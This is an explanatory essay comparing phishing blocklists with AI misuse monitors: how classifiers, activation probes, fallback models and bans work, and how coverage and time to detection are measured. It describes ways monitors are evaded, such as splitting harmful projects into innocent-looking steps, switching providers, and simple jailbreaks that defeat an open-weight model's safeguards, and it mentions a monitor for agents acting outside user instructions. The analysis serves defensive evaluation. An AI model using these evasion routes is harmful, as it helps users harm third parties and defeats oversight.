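# What phishing blocklists can teach real-time monitoring of AI misuse

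## How phishing blocklists and AI misuse monitors work

Phishing is a fraud in which a criminal sets up a website that imitates a bank's or an email provider's and gets people to type in passwords, card numbers or other private data. For about twenty years, web browsers have protected their users with blocklists (called "blacklists" in older papers), which are lists of harmful web addresses that the browser checks before it shows a page. The best known is Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox use. Google (2024) put its reach at more than 5 billion devices. At the end of 2019 it protected roughly 80 percent of desktop users and 92 percent of mobile users, according to market-share figures in *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020), a long-running measurement of three blocklists.

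Companies that run AI models as an online service now use monitors to do a similar job. The monitors are meant to stop people from using the models for harm, such as writing attack software or working towards a biological weapon. A monitor is separate from the model's own training. It reads the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can flag or stop an exchange.

Researchers have measured phishing blocklists for most of the time that blocklists have existed, and they know a fair amount about how many sites the lists catch, how long that takes, and how attackers respond. The public record on AI misuse monitors is much shorter, and a good deal of it comes from the companies that run them. How much two decades of blocklist research can teach the builders of AI monitors depends on how similar the two defences are, so this section explains how each one works.

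### A phishing attack from start to finish

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the stages of a typical large-scale phishing attack. In an attack on a payment company's customers, for example, the attacker first gets access to a server, often by breaking into one that hosts a legitimate website, and puts a copy of the company's login page on it. This takes little skill because underground sellers offer phishing kits, which are ready-made packages containing all the software for a fake site, often with tools for installing it on a hacked server. The attacker then sends out links, mostly by email, with a message that calls for quick action, perhaps about a billing error. Some recipients click the link and enter the requested information.

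The stages so far happen in order, but the later ones overlap. At some point an anti-phishing organisation detects the site, and browsers start to show a warning in place of the page. Meanwhile the attacker tries the stolen passwords on the real service or makes payments with stolen card details. Eventually the site goes offline, because a hosting company removes it or the attacker has finished with it. In the best case for defenders, the warning appears before the first victim arrives, but otherwise victims can keep coming for a long time.

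The delay between stealing a password and using it gives defenders a second chance to protect the account. Oest and Zhang's team worked with a large financial company that could recognise some of its customers among the visitors to phishing pages, and they secured tens of thousands of accounts during the study.

### How an address gets onto a blocklist

A blocklist can only warn about a site after somebody has found it, which is why Geer and Oest call such lists reactive in *Effectively Monitoring the Health of the Anti-phishing Ecosystem*. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*, by Google engineers Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif (2010), describes in detail how the system that Google switched on in November 2008 adds addresses to a blocklist. Many details have surely changed since, but the order of the steps is still a good guide.

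At that time Google collected about five million web addresses a day from spam in Gmail and about a thousand a day from user reports. An address from spam entered the system only if several Gmail users had received it, to avoid opening a link personal to one of them. The software then examined the address alone. It dropped anything on a hand-made list of 2,778 large, safe sites and noted signs of phishing in the rest, such as a number in place of the site's name, or a long string of names before the real domain, so that the victim of a fake bank page sees the bank's name first.

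A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, then loaded the page much as a user's browser would, recorded its text, images and code, and looked up where the site was hosted. (A phisher can disguise an address, but the hosting records must be correct for victims to reach the page.) A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, used all of these features to estimate the probability that the page was phishing. If the probability was high enough, the system added the address to the list without human review. People reviewed less than one percent of the input. Checking by hand was much slower. At PhishTank, where volunteers verify suspected addresses, the median wait was over ten hours in March 2009 and over fifty in June.

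Google retrained the model every day on about ten million samples from the previous three months, using labels from the published list. Because the model's own classifications contributed to that list, a mistake on it could train the model to make more mistakes of the same kind. Google manually reviewed user reports partly to break this feedback loop.

Google then sends the finished list to browsers in hashed form. A hash function turns an address of any length into a number of fixed length that can't simply be converted back into the address, and the list holds only the first part of each number. Google's *Local List Mode* describes the older arrangement, in which the browser stores the list on the device, hashes each address the user opens, and contacts Google only if the first part of the hash matches an entry on the list. Chrome's stored list could be out of date because it was downloaded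 only every 30 to 60 minutes, so in 2024 Google moved Chrome's default check to its own servers.

Google's developer documentation describes this as a move from allowing by default to checking by default. The browser now stores a list of sites that are probably safe. If an address isn't on it, the browser sends the first four bytes of the address's hash to Google, which returns the full hashes of any known threats that start with those bytes. The browser compares them with the address's full hash. If one matches, it warns the user, who can still choose to continue. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion different values, so many addresses can share one. According to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, the request also passes through an outside company's server that hides the user's network address.

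Faster delivery doesn't help against a site that nobody has confirmed as harmful yet, and Google acknowledges this limit of the standard check. Users who opt into Enhanced protection send Google the addresses they visit and a sample of page content, so Chrome can warn them about pages that are new to Google. This mode is much closer than the standard check to what AI companies do.

### How a request passes through an AI service

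Suspicious exchanges take place on an AI company's own system, so the company doesn't have to go looking for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published accounts that differ in detail but together give a fairly complete picture of what happens after, for example, someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a network.

The input check comes first. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic's help page for two of its Claude models, classifiers run on every request. A classifier is a trained model that scores content as harmful or harmless. These classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can set one off.

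The model then begins to answer or refuses, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, describes this training as one layer of protection, system-level classifiers as another, and offline detection and disruption as a third. For higher-risk uses, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), small classifiers, usually called probes, also read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes to produce each piece of text) while it answers. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines it, and then either ends the answer or lets it continue.

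OpenAI also scans all conversations in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's rules classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if that type is high-risk. Anthropic also uses a first check that takes little compute, followed by a more thorough one. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own.

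A flagged request is not always blocked. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers flag a request to Opus 5.5, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, but attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. Phishing defence has no real counterpart to this fallback, which would be like a browser showing a less harmful version of a page that might be malicious.

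Some monitoring happens after the fact. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, looks for patterns across a customer's use: how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. It treats repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) as a sign of intent. Another AI model may review flagged material, and an authorised employee may look at it if the automated result is too uncertain. Microsoft then emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to be exempt from human review, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for them.

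OpenAI's measures against accounts range from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to suspension and bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. The ban total does not measure dangerous misuse, because Anthropic can ban an account for breaking any of its terms, including the rules on which countries it serves.

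(OpenAI also runs a monitor for misalignment, which looks for an AI agent acting outside its user's instructions. That problem needs no malicious user, and the comparison with phishing concerns misuse by people.)

### Judging the content and judging the source

Both defences combine content-based and reputation-based monitoring. The first examines the page or exchange itself, and the second judges the domain or account behind it by its history and identity.

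Google's 2008 system read the page and also used a reputation score that Gmail had calculated for the domain, roughly the share of the domain's email that wasn't spam. The 2,778 safe sites passed on reputation alone, since the software never looked at their pages. The blocklist itself also combines the two methods, because a person or program judges a page's content once and the browser then relies on the address.

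An AI monitor mostly has to judge each exchange from scratch, because people can phrase the same request in so many ways that a list of known bad prompts would probably catch little. The one exception is child sexual abuse material, where the same files come back unchanged and AI companies do use lists. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation cases, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing uploads with hashes of known abuse material, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for material not yet on any list.

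AI misuse monitors draw evidence of reputation from the user's account. Anthropic says it is working to factor "account trust signals" into its safeguards. OpenAI has its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and allows vetted security researchers and biologists more than ordinary users. However, a bad reputation may consist largely of old content judgements, so the two kinds of evidence are less independent than they seem. Microsoft's abuse score, for example, rises with the number and severity of the classifier's flags, so a classifier that repeatedly wrongly flags a customer's legitimate work also raises that customer's abuse score.

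### What the measurements mean

Oest and Safaei's team divide a blocklist's performance into discovery, which is learning that a suspicious address exists, and detection, which is correctly judging an address already discovered. The team measures detection by coverage and speed. Coverage is the proportion of discovered phishing addresses that the blocklist lists at any point while they host phishing content. Speed is the delay between discovery and listing.

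A coverage figure depends heavily on which sites it is a share of. Suppose a blocklist discovers half of all live phishing sites and lists 90 percent of those it discovers. Its coverage is 90 percent by the *PhishTime* definition, but it catches only 45 percent of all live phishing sites. Delay figures similarly depend on whether the clock starts at the site's launch, the first victim, the first report or discovery, so "time to detection" is informative only when its starting point is stated.

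People who build classifiers use other measures, which Whittaker and colleagues define in a footnote:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases in a test set that the classifier flags.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful.

To these one can add the flag rate, the share of all traffic that gets a flag, rightly or wrongly. If a fraction *p* of the traffic is harmful, then

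flag rate = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate.

Suppose a classifier monitors a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, with 90 percent recall and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate. It flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, for a flag rate of 0.109 percent and a precision of only about 8 percent. If recall fell to zero, the flag rate would still be 0.1 percent. So when misuse is rare, a company's flag rate is almost useless for estimating how much misuse gets through.

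Google had the same problem. Its classifier examined hundreds of millions of pages in the first half of 2009 and listed 165,382 of them. A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would have meant 100,000 wrongful listings for every hundred million harmless pages. The rate had to be lower, and Whittaker and colleagues put it "well below" 0.1 percent.

Recall is the closest measure to coverage, but it depends on which cases people put in the test set. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators found, and synthetic examples. This is a sensible test set, but it can't include real cases that nobody noticed, so a monitor could have high recall on it and still have poor coverage of what attackers actually do.

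An AI company can see every exchange on its service, so discovering misuse within a single exchange is fairly easy. But OpenAI's description of the threat includes users who spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts and products, in steps that are each permissible. The company can see every step of such a project but may not discover that the steps belong together.

### Who gets the protection

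The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Phishing | AI misuse | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Exchange | One site can serve many victims; an exchange happens once |
| Domain | Account | The AI company issues the account and can close it; the blocklist operator doesn't control the domain |
| Crawler | Monitor | The crawler visits from outside; the monitor reads from inside the service |
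| Victim | Third party | The victim sees the warning; the third party is absent |

The largest difference, shown in the last row, is that a browser protects its user from strangers, while an AI monitor tries to stop its user from harming other people.

A browser's user is on the defender's side, and can report bad sites and share extra data in return for better warnings. Google doesn't need to know who is asking about an address, because it has no reason to suspect them. An AI company has to consider that its user may be the attacker, who won't report the misuse. Victims could report it, but they may never learn that a model was involved.

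Unlike a phisher, who is an outsider to the blocklist, someone misusing a model is a customer of the company that monitors it. They find out at once when a request fails and can try another wording, but the company can do things to them that Google can't do to a phisher, such as switching them to a weaker model or asking for proof of identity.

It also makes the judgement harder. Whittaker and colleagues define a phishing page as one that claims, without permission, to act for a third party to mislead visitors. If a page claims to act for a bank, the bank can say whether it gave permission, and if it did, the page isn't phishing. A misuse monitor has no such test for a request to find the weak points in a piece of software. A defender and an attacker may send the request in the same words, and the software's owner may not know either one.

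## Coverage: what share of attacks is caught

Two published estimates of the share of phishing pages that Google Safe Browsing catches differ widely. In 2019, for the PhishTime study, Oest and colleagues put harmless imitations of phishing pages online, and Google's list came to include 92.9 percent of those that made no attempt to hide. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tracked 286,237 real phishing addresses over five months and found only 18.4 percent of them on the list. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each team told Google beforehand and counted as a success. Anyone who measures an AI monitor has to make the same two choices.

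### How the two teams got their figures

In January 2019, Oest's team watched 4,393 real phishing addresses that imitated PayPal and studied the ones that stayed off the blocklists. To reproduce what they had seen, they then launched 2,862 copies of PayPal's login page in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020, with PayPal's permission. To keep the public safe, they gave the full addresses only to anti-phishing organisations and discarded anything typed into the forms.

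The researchers tried to make sure that only the page itself could reveal that it was phishing. They put the pages on new .com domains named with random English words, and registered them six months ahead so that they wouldn't look newly bought. For the coverage experiments, they reported every address at launch to Google through a direct channel and to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that pools phishing reports. They also emailed four other organisations. For the next week, their machines checked each page for a warning at least every ten minutes in six desktop browsers.

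The 92.9 percent comes from Experiment A, the baseline, which used 54 pages per round and no evasion. Google's list caught every page in four rounds and all but one in October. In September it caught 64.8 percent, and without that round the average is 99.6 percent. The team traced the drop mainly to PayPal's own detection system, whose crawler had stopped visiting most of the pages reported to it, and PayPal fixed the fault. Google had also received the September addresses directly, so a report did not guarantee a listing. Google's list probably relied on other organisations' checks more than an outsider would guess.

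Even when the list covered a page, not everyone who relied on the list got a warning. On phones, Chrome and Safari warned about only 57.8 percent of the same pages, although both used Google's data.

Lee and colleagues studied pages that others had reported instead of building and reporting their own. They collected addresses from APWG's feed as they came in and sent an automated browser to each one every 30 minutes until the page failed to load three times in a row. They also downloaded Google's list over the same five months and found 52,696 matches.

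| | PhishTime, Experiment A | *7 Days Later* |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 324 copies of one login page | 286,237 real addresses, 1,654 imitated brands |
| Did the team tell Google? | Yes, directly | No |
| Evasion | None | Whatever the attackers used |
| Time online | One week | Median 5.5 hours after entering the feed |
| What counts as caught | A warning while the page is up | A listing at any time, even after the page has gone |
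| Coverage | 92.9% | 18.4% |

### Why the figures differ

Oest's team reported their test pages directly to take discovery out of the measurement. When Google already has a page's address, a miss is mostly a failure of detection. In Lee and colleagues' data, a miss can mean either that Google checked the page and misjudged it or that Google never found it. If Google detected real sites as well as it detected the test pages, catching 18.4 percent of them would mean it had discovered only about a fifth.

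Real sites may be harder to detect than test pages, but the first stage of PhishTime suggests that reporting a site also makes a great deal of difference. Those 4,393 addresses were real, and the team reported any that Google and the other lists had missed. Two hours later, only 183, about 4 percent, were still unlisted. PayPal is a single brand with an active security team, so this result may overstate how well the lists usually do.

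A 2019 result casts doubt on the discovery explanation, though. Every address in Lee and colleagues' data was already in APWG's feed, and they suggest that Google, which isn't an APWG member, lacks that feed's data. But when Oest's team reported pages to APWG alone in 2019, 98.1 percent of them reached Google's list. Perhaps Google got APWG's data through a third organisation then and later stopped getting it. If not, something besides discovery must account for a good part of the gap.

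One candidate is that real sites die quickly. Addresses that never appeared on Google's list had a median lifespan of 2.67 hours after entering the feed, against 7.86 hours for those that did. The test pages stayed up for a week whatever happened, so a slow check could still succeed. (The lifespan figures are rough. Lee and colleagues give means of 55.89 hours for listed sites and 35.96 for unlisted ones, which should combine to about 40 hours, but they report an overall mean of 54.04.)

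Many phishing links redirect the visitor to a second address that holds the actual page. Lee and colleagues found that these links were about eight times less likely to be on Google's list. They also identified 1,994 groups of addresses that used redirection heavily. Google's list had entries from 189 of these groups, and the entries included the destination for only 29 of them.

The 18.4 percent includes sites that were already down when Google listed them, which Lee and colleagues put at 83.93 percent of the listings. PhishTime's definition of coverage counts a listing only if the page is still up. By that definition, Google covered about 8,500 of the 286,237 addresses, or 3 percent. The median delay before listing was 5.8 hours, but a minority of very late listings raised the mean to four and a half days. Sites still up when Google listed them lasted another 7.2 days on average, so those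 listings could have protected many people.

"Down" here means that the researchers' browser could no longer load the page. About 3 percent of the sites came back later, and a site that had started blocking the researchers would seem down even though victims could still open it. The 3 percent coverage figure is therefore probably somewhat too low.

### What the downloaded list leaves out

Lee and colleagues may also have missed some matches because of how they consulted the list. *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro, 2019) describes the two services that Google offered to outside software. One checks whether a single address is listed, and the other supplies a downloadable list of partial hashes, like the one that Chrome used to store. Lee and colleagues used the downloadable list and collected about 10.2 million entries.

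The lag in a downloaded list can't explain the 18.4 percent, because Lee and colleagues counted listings no matter how late they came. But it could inflate the share of listings that seemed to arrive after a site had gone offline. When Google first offered live checks in Chrome in December 2019, it said they could save up to 30 minutes, a sizeable part of a 2.67-hour lifespan.

Entries that never matched would matter more. Google can list a whole domain or folder, and software that compares only the exact address will miss such an entry. Lee and colleagues' brief description of their matching doesn't mention this case. Chrome's live check may also use entries that the downloadable list lacks, and users of Enhanced protection can get a warning about a page that is on no list. Entries that Google added and quickly removed are a less likely source of error, because Oest's team saw no removal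 sooner than 29 days after the report.

Matching on only four bytes can also produce false matches, but not many. There are 10.2 million entries and 4.3 billion possible four-byte values, so an address has about a 0.24 percent chance of matching by accident. That comes to about 700 of the 286,237 addresses.

The size of the undercount is unknown because Lee and colleagues did not open the addresses in an ordinary copy of Chrome. For the undercount to explain the whole gap, the downloaded list would have to miss four out of every five sites that Chrome blocks, which seems too many.

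### Counting attacks and counting harm

Both coverage figures count every address equally, however many people it fooled. But in *Sunrise to Sunset*, a tenth of the attacks accounted for 89 percent of victim visits.

Suppose 100 phishing sites have visits divided in that way, and a blocklist catches 18 of them as soon as they launch. Its coverage by count is 18 percent, but it prevents about 90 percent of the visits if the 18 include the ten largest sites, and about 2 percent if all 18 are small.

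Lee and colleagues argue that Google gives priority to high-impact sites, because the sites it listed stayed online longer than those it didn't. This is weak evidence, because Google has more time to find a site that stays online longer, and a site may last for weeks because too few people visit it for anyone to complain. A proper test would need a count of visits before and after the listing.

In Twitter data that is now several years old, Bell and colleagues found 376 blocklisted links in one month that had been shortened with Bitly. The links had drawn a total of 991,012 clicks, or about 2,600 each. But those clicks didn't necessarily lead to stolen passwords, and the total doesn't separate clicks made before a link was blocklisted from those made after.

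There is also no complete list of phishing sites to use as the denominator. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) combined APWG's feed of 2,184,835 addresses with six smaller feeds, which added 109,432 addresses that APWG's didn't have. The smaller feeds added these in five months, while APWG's total built up over 39 months, at an average of about 280,000 per five months.

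Some of those extra addresses may be false reports, or different links to a site that APWG already knew. But they also included 68,673 domains that were missing from APWG's feed, so even the largest feed is incomplete. Combining feeds can't reveal sites that nobody reported to any of them, so a blocklist's coverage is always a share of the attacks that somebody noticed.

### What an AI company can see

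An AI company appears to avoid this problem because it can see every exchange on its service, which in principle gives it a complete denominator. How far this holds depends on three assumptions: the company can examine all the traffic it serves, it can see enough of a harmful project to recognise it, and harmful projects use its service.

Contracts can weaken the first assumption, as Microsoft's exemption from human review does for some customers. If a provider promised to keep no records, an automatic classifier could still read each exchange as it happened, but nobody could go back later to look for patterns or check what the classifier had missed. For those customers, the provider would lose much of its advantage over a blocklist operator.

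The second assumption fails when someone spreads a project over several companies. One company's model might help map a network while another's helps write a program, and each request could pass for ordinary work. Even a company that links everything a customer does on its service sees only its part of the project. Separate phishing feeds have a similar problem, but a phishing address looks the same to everyone who receives it, while two halves of a project may have nothing visible in common.

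Coverage can also be misleading when blocked users switch to another company's service. If a company blocks nine in ten harmful requests on its own service, it can accurately report 90 percent coverage, but it has prevented none of the harm if every blocked user gets the same help elsewhere.

Phishers can't avoid blocklists by changing hosting providers, because the victim's browser checks the page wherever it is hosted. An AI monitor is run by the company that supplies the attacker's model, and the attacker can switch to another supplier.

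### Models that nobody monitors

Attackers can even run a model on their own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that classifiers, monitors and bans all depend on control over access, so a developer can't impose them on every copy once the weights are public. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when it is downloaded, but a person who has the weights can often undo it easily.

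In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the group Epoch AI, compared downloadable models with closed ones on an index that combines cybersecurity tests. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) cautions that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

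AISI had used different tests earlier in the year and estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap was wider on its longer tests, in which a model works through a simulated network attack, than on its short tasks. The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May 2026 estimate of four months for AI models in general.

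A model that is six or seven months behind is still dangerous. Another Epoch study, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic, which published that study, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested two other downloadable models.

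For AI companies, this puts a time limit on what a monitor can prevent. While only closed models can carry out a certain kind of attack, blocking it on every closed service may stop it altogether. Some months later, a blocked user can download a model that can carry out the attack. The block may still discourage people who lack the skill or hardware to run one, and they may be most of the people who try. But the studies above measure what downloadable models can do and give little evidence of how many people use them for harm, which an AI company can't find out from its own records.

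### Why test results are not coverage

If the company asks only what share of the misuse on its own service its classifiers catch, the figure it is most likely to have is recall on a test set written by a red team, a group of people hired to attack the system. This kind of test shares a strength and a weakness with Experiment A. The testers made the harmful cases themselves, so they know how many there are and can count the misses, but the result applies only to the cases they chose to make.

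Real misuse comes in several kinds, and a classifier will be better at some than at others. If *w* is the share of real misuse that belongs to a given kind, and *r* is the classifier's recall on that kind, then

coverage = the sum of *w* × *r* over all kinds.

Recall on a test set is calculated the same way as coverage, but with the testers' mix of cases instead of the real one. A classifier might catch 95 percent of direct requests for harmful help and 20 percent of harmful requests split into innocent-looking steps. On a test set with nine direct requests for every split one, its recall would be 87.5 percent. If real misuse is 60 percent split requests and 40 percent direct ones, its coverage would be 50 percent.

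A test can also understate coverage, because red teams tend to be more skilled and persistent than the average person with bad intentions. If broken-up requests make up four-fifths of the test set but only a tenth of real misuse, the same classifier catches 35 percent of the test set and 87.5 percent of real misuse. A test result is therefore not a reliable lower or upper limit on coverage in practice.

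The mix matters this much for real blocklists too. Across the PhishTime experiments, Google's coverage ranged from 100 percent to zero, depending on how the pages were hidden. Reporting recall separately for each kind of misuse would help, because readers could then apply their own guess about the mix. It wouldn't help with kinds of misuse the testers never thought of, which affect real-world recall but are missing from the test.

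### Estimating what got past two monitors

One way to estimate the number of missed cases without knowing the total is to run two separate searches of the same population. Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see all at once.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two monitors read the same traffic, and people have checked all of the flags and thrown out the false alarms. Monitor A found 80 harmful exchanges, monitor B found 60, and 48 of these were the same. B therefore found 48 of A's 80, or 60 percent. If the two monitors work independently, B should have found 60 percent of all the harmful exchanges as well, and since it found 60, the total should be 100:

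estimated total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100.

Together the monitors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different exchanges, which leaves about 8 that both of them missed.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Two monitors from one company may well have learned from similar examples and so tend to miss the same things. For example, the 100 exchanges above might be only the easy cases, and there might be another 100 hard ones of which each monitor finds just 10.

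| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by A | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by B | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Found by both | 48 | 1 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 8 | 81 | 89 |

The company sees only the totals for A, B and both. From these it calculates 90 × 70 ÷ 49, or about 129 harmful exchanges. It has found 111, so it concludes that it missed about 18, but it really missed 89. The estimate is too low because cases that were hard for one monitor were also hard for the other, even though the monitors were independent within each group. A found mostly easy cases, and B caught a larger share of those than of all harmful exchanges. If neither monitor could find any hard cases, the estimate would be 8 missed out of 100, and the company couldn't tell from the totals that another 100 existed.

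Shared blind spots always push the estimate down. Monitors that specialise in different kinds of misuse push it up, because they share fewer finds than chance would produce. False alarms that the checking misses usually push it up too. For example, 40 false alarms among A's finds would raise the first estimate from 100 to 150. Precision is normally low when misuse is rare, so the checking would be a large job.

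A company can make the estimate more trustworthy by pairing monitors that rely on different evidence, such as one that analyzes the conversation and one that uses only payment and login records. Phishing researchers can't easily do the same with existing feeds, because the feeds pass addresses to one another, which inflates the overlap. Lim and colleagues also collected their feeds over different periods.

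The obvious alternative is to read a random sample of the exchanges that nothing flagged. This avoids the assumption of independence but needs an enormous sample. In the earlier example of a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, a classifier with 90 percent recall misses 10. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of missed misuse was below about 300 per million, which is three times the rate of all misuse in the example. For a 95 percent chance of seeing even one of the missed 10, they would have to read about 260,000. A more thorough AI model could do the reading, but the estimate would then leave out any misuse that model failed to recognize.

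## Time to detection: how much harm comes before the flag

Coverage counts a warning the same whether it appears before the first victim or after nearly all of them. To work out how much harm the warnings prevent, researchers also need to know when the victims came. That is hard to observe because victims visit the attacker's server, not the defender's. One team worked around this with help from a large financial company.

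### A year of visits to phishing pages

Many phishing pages load images or scripts directly from the website they imitate, and some send the victim to the real site afterwards. Either way, the real company's server receives a request that includes the phishing page's address. For *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest and colleagues used these requests, in a system they called Golden Hour, to count visits to phishing pages that neither they nor the company controlled. If the visitor's browser also sent a cookie from an earlier visit to the real site, the company could identify the customer.

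The data run from October 2018 to September 2019. After removing false matches, the team had 19.4 million events on 404,628 distinct phishing addresses. Known customers produced 4.85 million of the events and automated crawlers 3.76 million. (The paper's abstract gives 4.8 million victims, but this seems to be the number of events. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so there were probably far fewer people.)

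For the timeline, the team looked only at customers whose accounts an attacker later entered or used for a fraudulent transaction. Nearly all of these people must have typed in their passwords. "Detection" means the moment the address appeared in APWG's feed or the company's own.

| Average time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | First visit by a non-victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
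| 8 h 44 min before detection | First victim |
| 0 | The address appears in a feed |
| About 7 h after detection | Browser warnings reach their full effect |
| 12 h 26 min after detection | Last victim |

The average attack therefore lasted 21 hours from first victim to last, and 62.73 percent of the victims came before detection. (The paper's introduction puts 37.73 percent after detection, which makes slightly more than 100. Since 62.73 is also the paper's figure for the share of traffic from mobile devices, the right number may be 62.27.)

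Detection protected users only once browsers began showing warnings. To estimate how quickly that happened, the team compared the number of victims each hour who used browsers with built-in protection with the number who used any browser. By this measure, attacks were 71.5 percent as effective one hour after detection as just before it, and 43.6 percent as effective after two hours. From the seventh hour, the figure stayed below 10 percent. The warnings worked very well once they appeared, but most victims had already visited the phishing sites by then.

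All of this describes attacks on the customers of one company. It was a popular target, accounting for 10.6 percent of the phishing hostnames in APWG's feed that had a known brand, and it ran its own detection system. Customers of a small bank with no such system might wait longer for a warning. Golden Hour also covered only 39.1 percent of the known phishing hostnames that imitated the company. It would have missed a page that hosted its own copies of every image and never sent the victim to the real site.

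### Which event starts the clock

On these averages, time to detection was 9.7 hours from the attacker's first test and 8.7 hours from the first victim. It would be much shorter if measured from the first report. In a separate set of phishing emails from September 2019, victims first reported a campaign an average of 9.62 hours after its first email arrived. A blocklist that added every site as soon as someone reported it would have a delay of zero by that measure, even though most victims might already have handed over their passwords.

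The PhishTime experiments avoided this problem because the team reported its pages at launch. The delays they measured are therefore good evidence of how fast a blocklist handles a report, but they leave out the hours a real site can spend online before anyone reports it.

The choice between median and mean can matter even more. *7 Days Later* gives a median delay of 5.8 hours and a mean of 4.5 days for the same listings. Suppose a blocklist flags nine sites after one hour and a tenth after 91 hours. The median is one hour and the mean is ten. The median describes the usual case better, but neither number accounts for how many victims each site had, and the tenth could have had most of them.

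Neither average includes the sites that never reached the list. If those sites are given an infinite delay, the mean becomes infinite, but the median stays finite as long as the list catches more than half of all sites. Google's list caught only 18.4 percent of the sites in *7 Days Later*, so its median delay would be infinite. *Golden Hour* likewise includes only sites that appeared in a feed. It also counted visits only within a week before or after each report, which keeps very long attacks from raising the averages.

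The measured length of an attack depends on what counts as one attack. The 21 hours apply to individual phishing addresses. When the team grouped addresses by domain, to capture attackers who kept putting up new pages in the same place, the average time from first victim to last was 13.55 days.

### A few attacks have most of the victims

The finding that a tenth of the attacks drew 89.13 percent of the visits by known customers also comes from this grouping by domain. The largest 5 percent drew 77.79 percent, and 20 campaigns accounted for nearly a quarter.

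These 20 campaigns varied widely. The biggest lasted 259 days and drew 145,306 visits, or about 560 a day. Another drew 49,627 visits in a single day. If defenders had shut down each campaign nine hours after it began, and visits had come at a steady rate, the long campaign would have had about 210 visits, less than 1% of its total. The one-day campaign would have had about 18,600, more than a third of its total.

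Speed was therefore crucial against the short campaign. A defender could have taken a week to act against the long one and still prevented nearly all the harm, provided that the action stopped the campaign. Often it didn't, because a browser warning applies to an address, and each new address the attackers moved to had to be flagged separately. Feeds reported 41 different addresses for the long campaign. When Oest and colleagues reported pages from the most sophisticated attacks, the attackers had moved to new addresses on the same server by the time warnings appeared.

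This is a good reason to distrust a falling average delay. A blocklist could halve its average by flagging thousands of small sites faster, yet protect hardly anyone. The share of victims who came before the flag, 63 percent in this study, is harder to measure but reflects the harm much more closely.

### Faster delivery of the same list

Chrome removed one source of delay in 2024 when it switched from a stored list to live checks. The stored list was refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes, but Google said in its announcement that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, so many appeared and disappeared between refreshes. A companion post, *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024), says instead that the average unsafe site exists for less than ten minutes. These claims are different because a few sites that last for months would raise the mean without changing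 how long most sites last. Neither post explains when a site's life begins.

Suppose a phishing site exists for ten minutes, visits arrive evenly, and Google judges it harmful after five. A browser using a stored list that refreshes every 30 minutes has a one in 30 chance of having the new entry one minute after the judgement, and a five in 30 chance after five minutes. Over the site's whole life, the list stops about 4 percent of visits, while a live check stops 50 percent.

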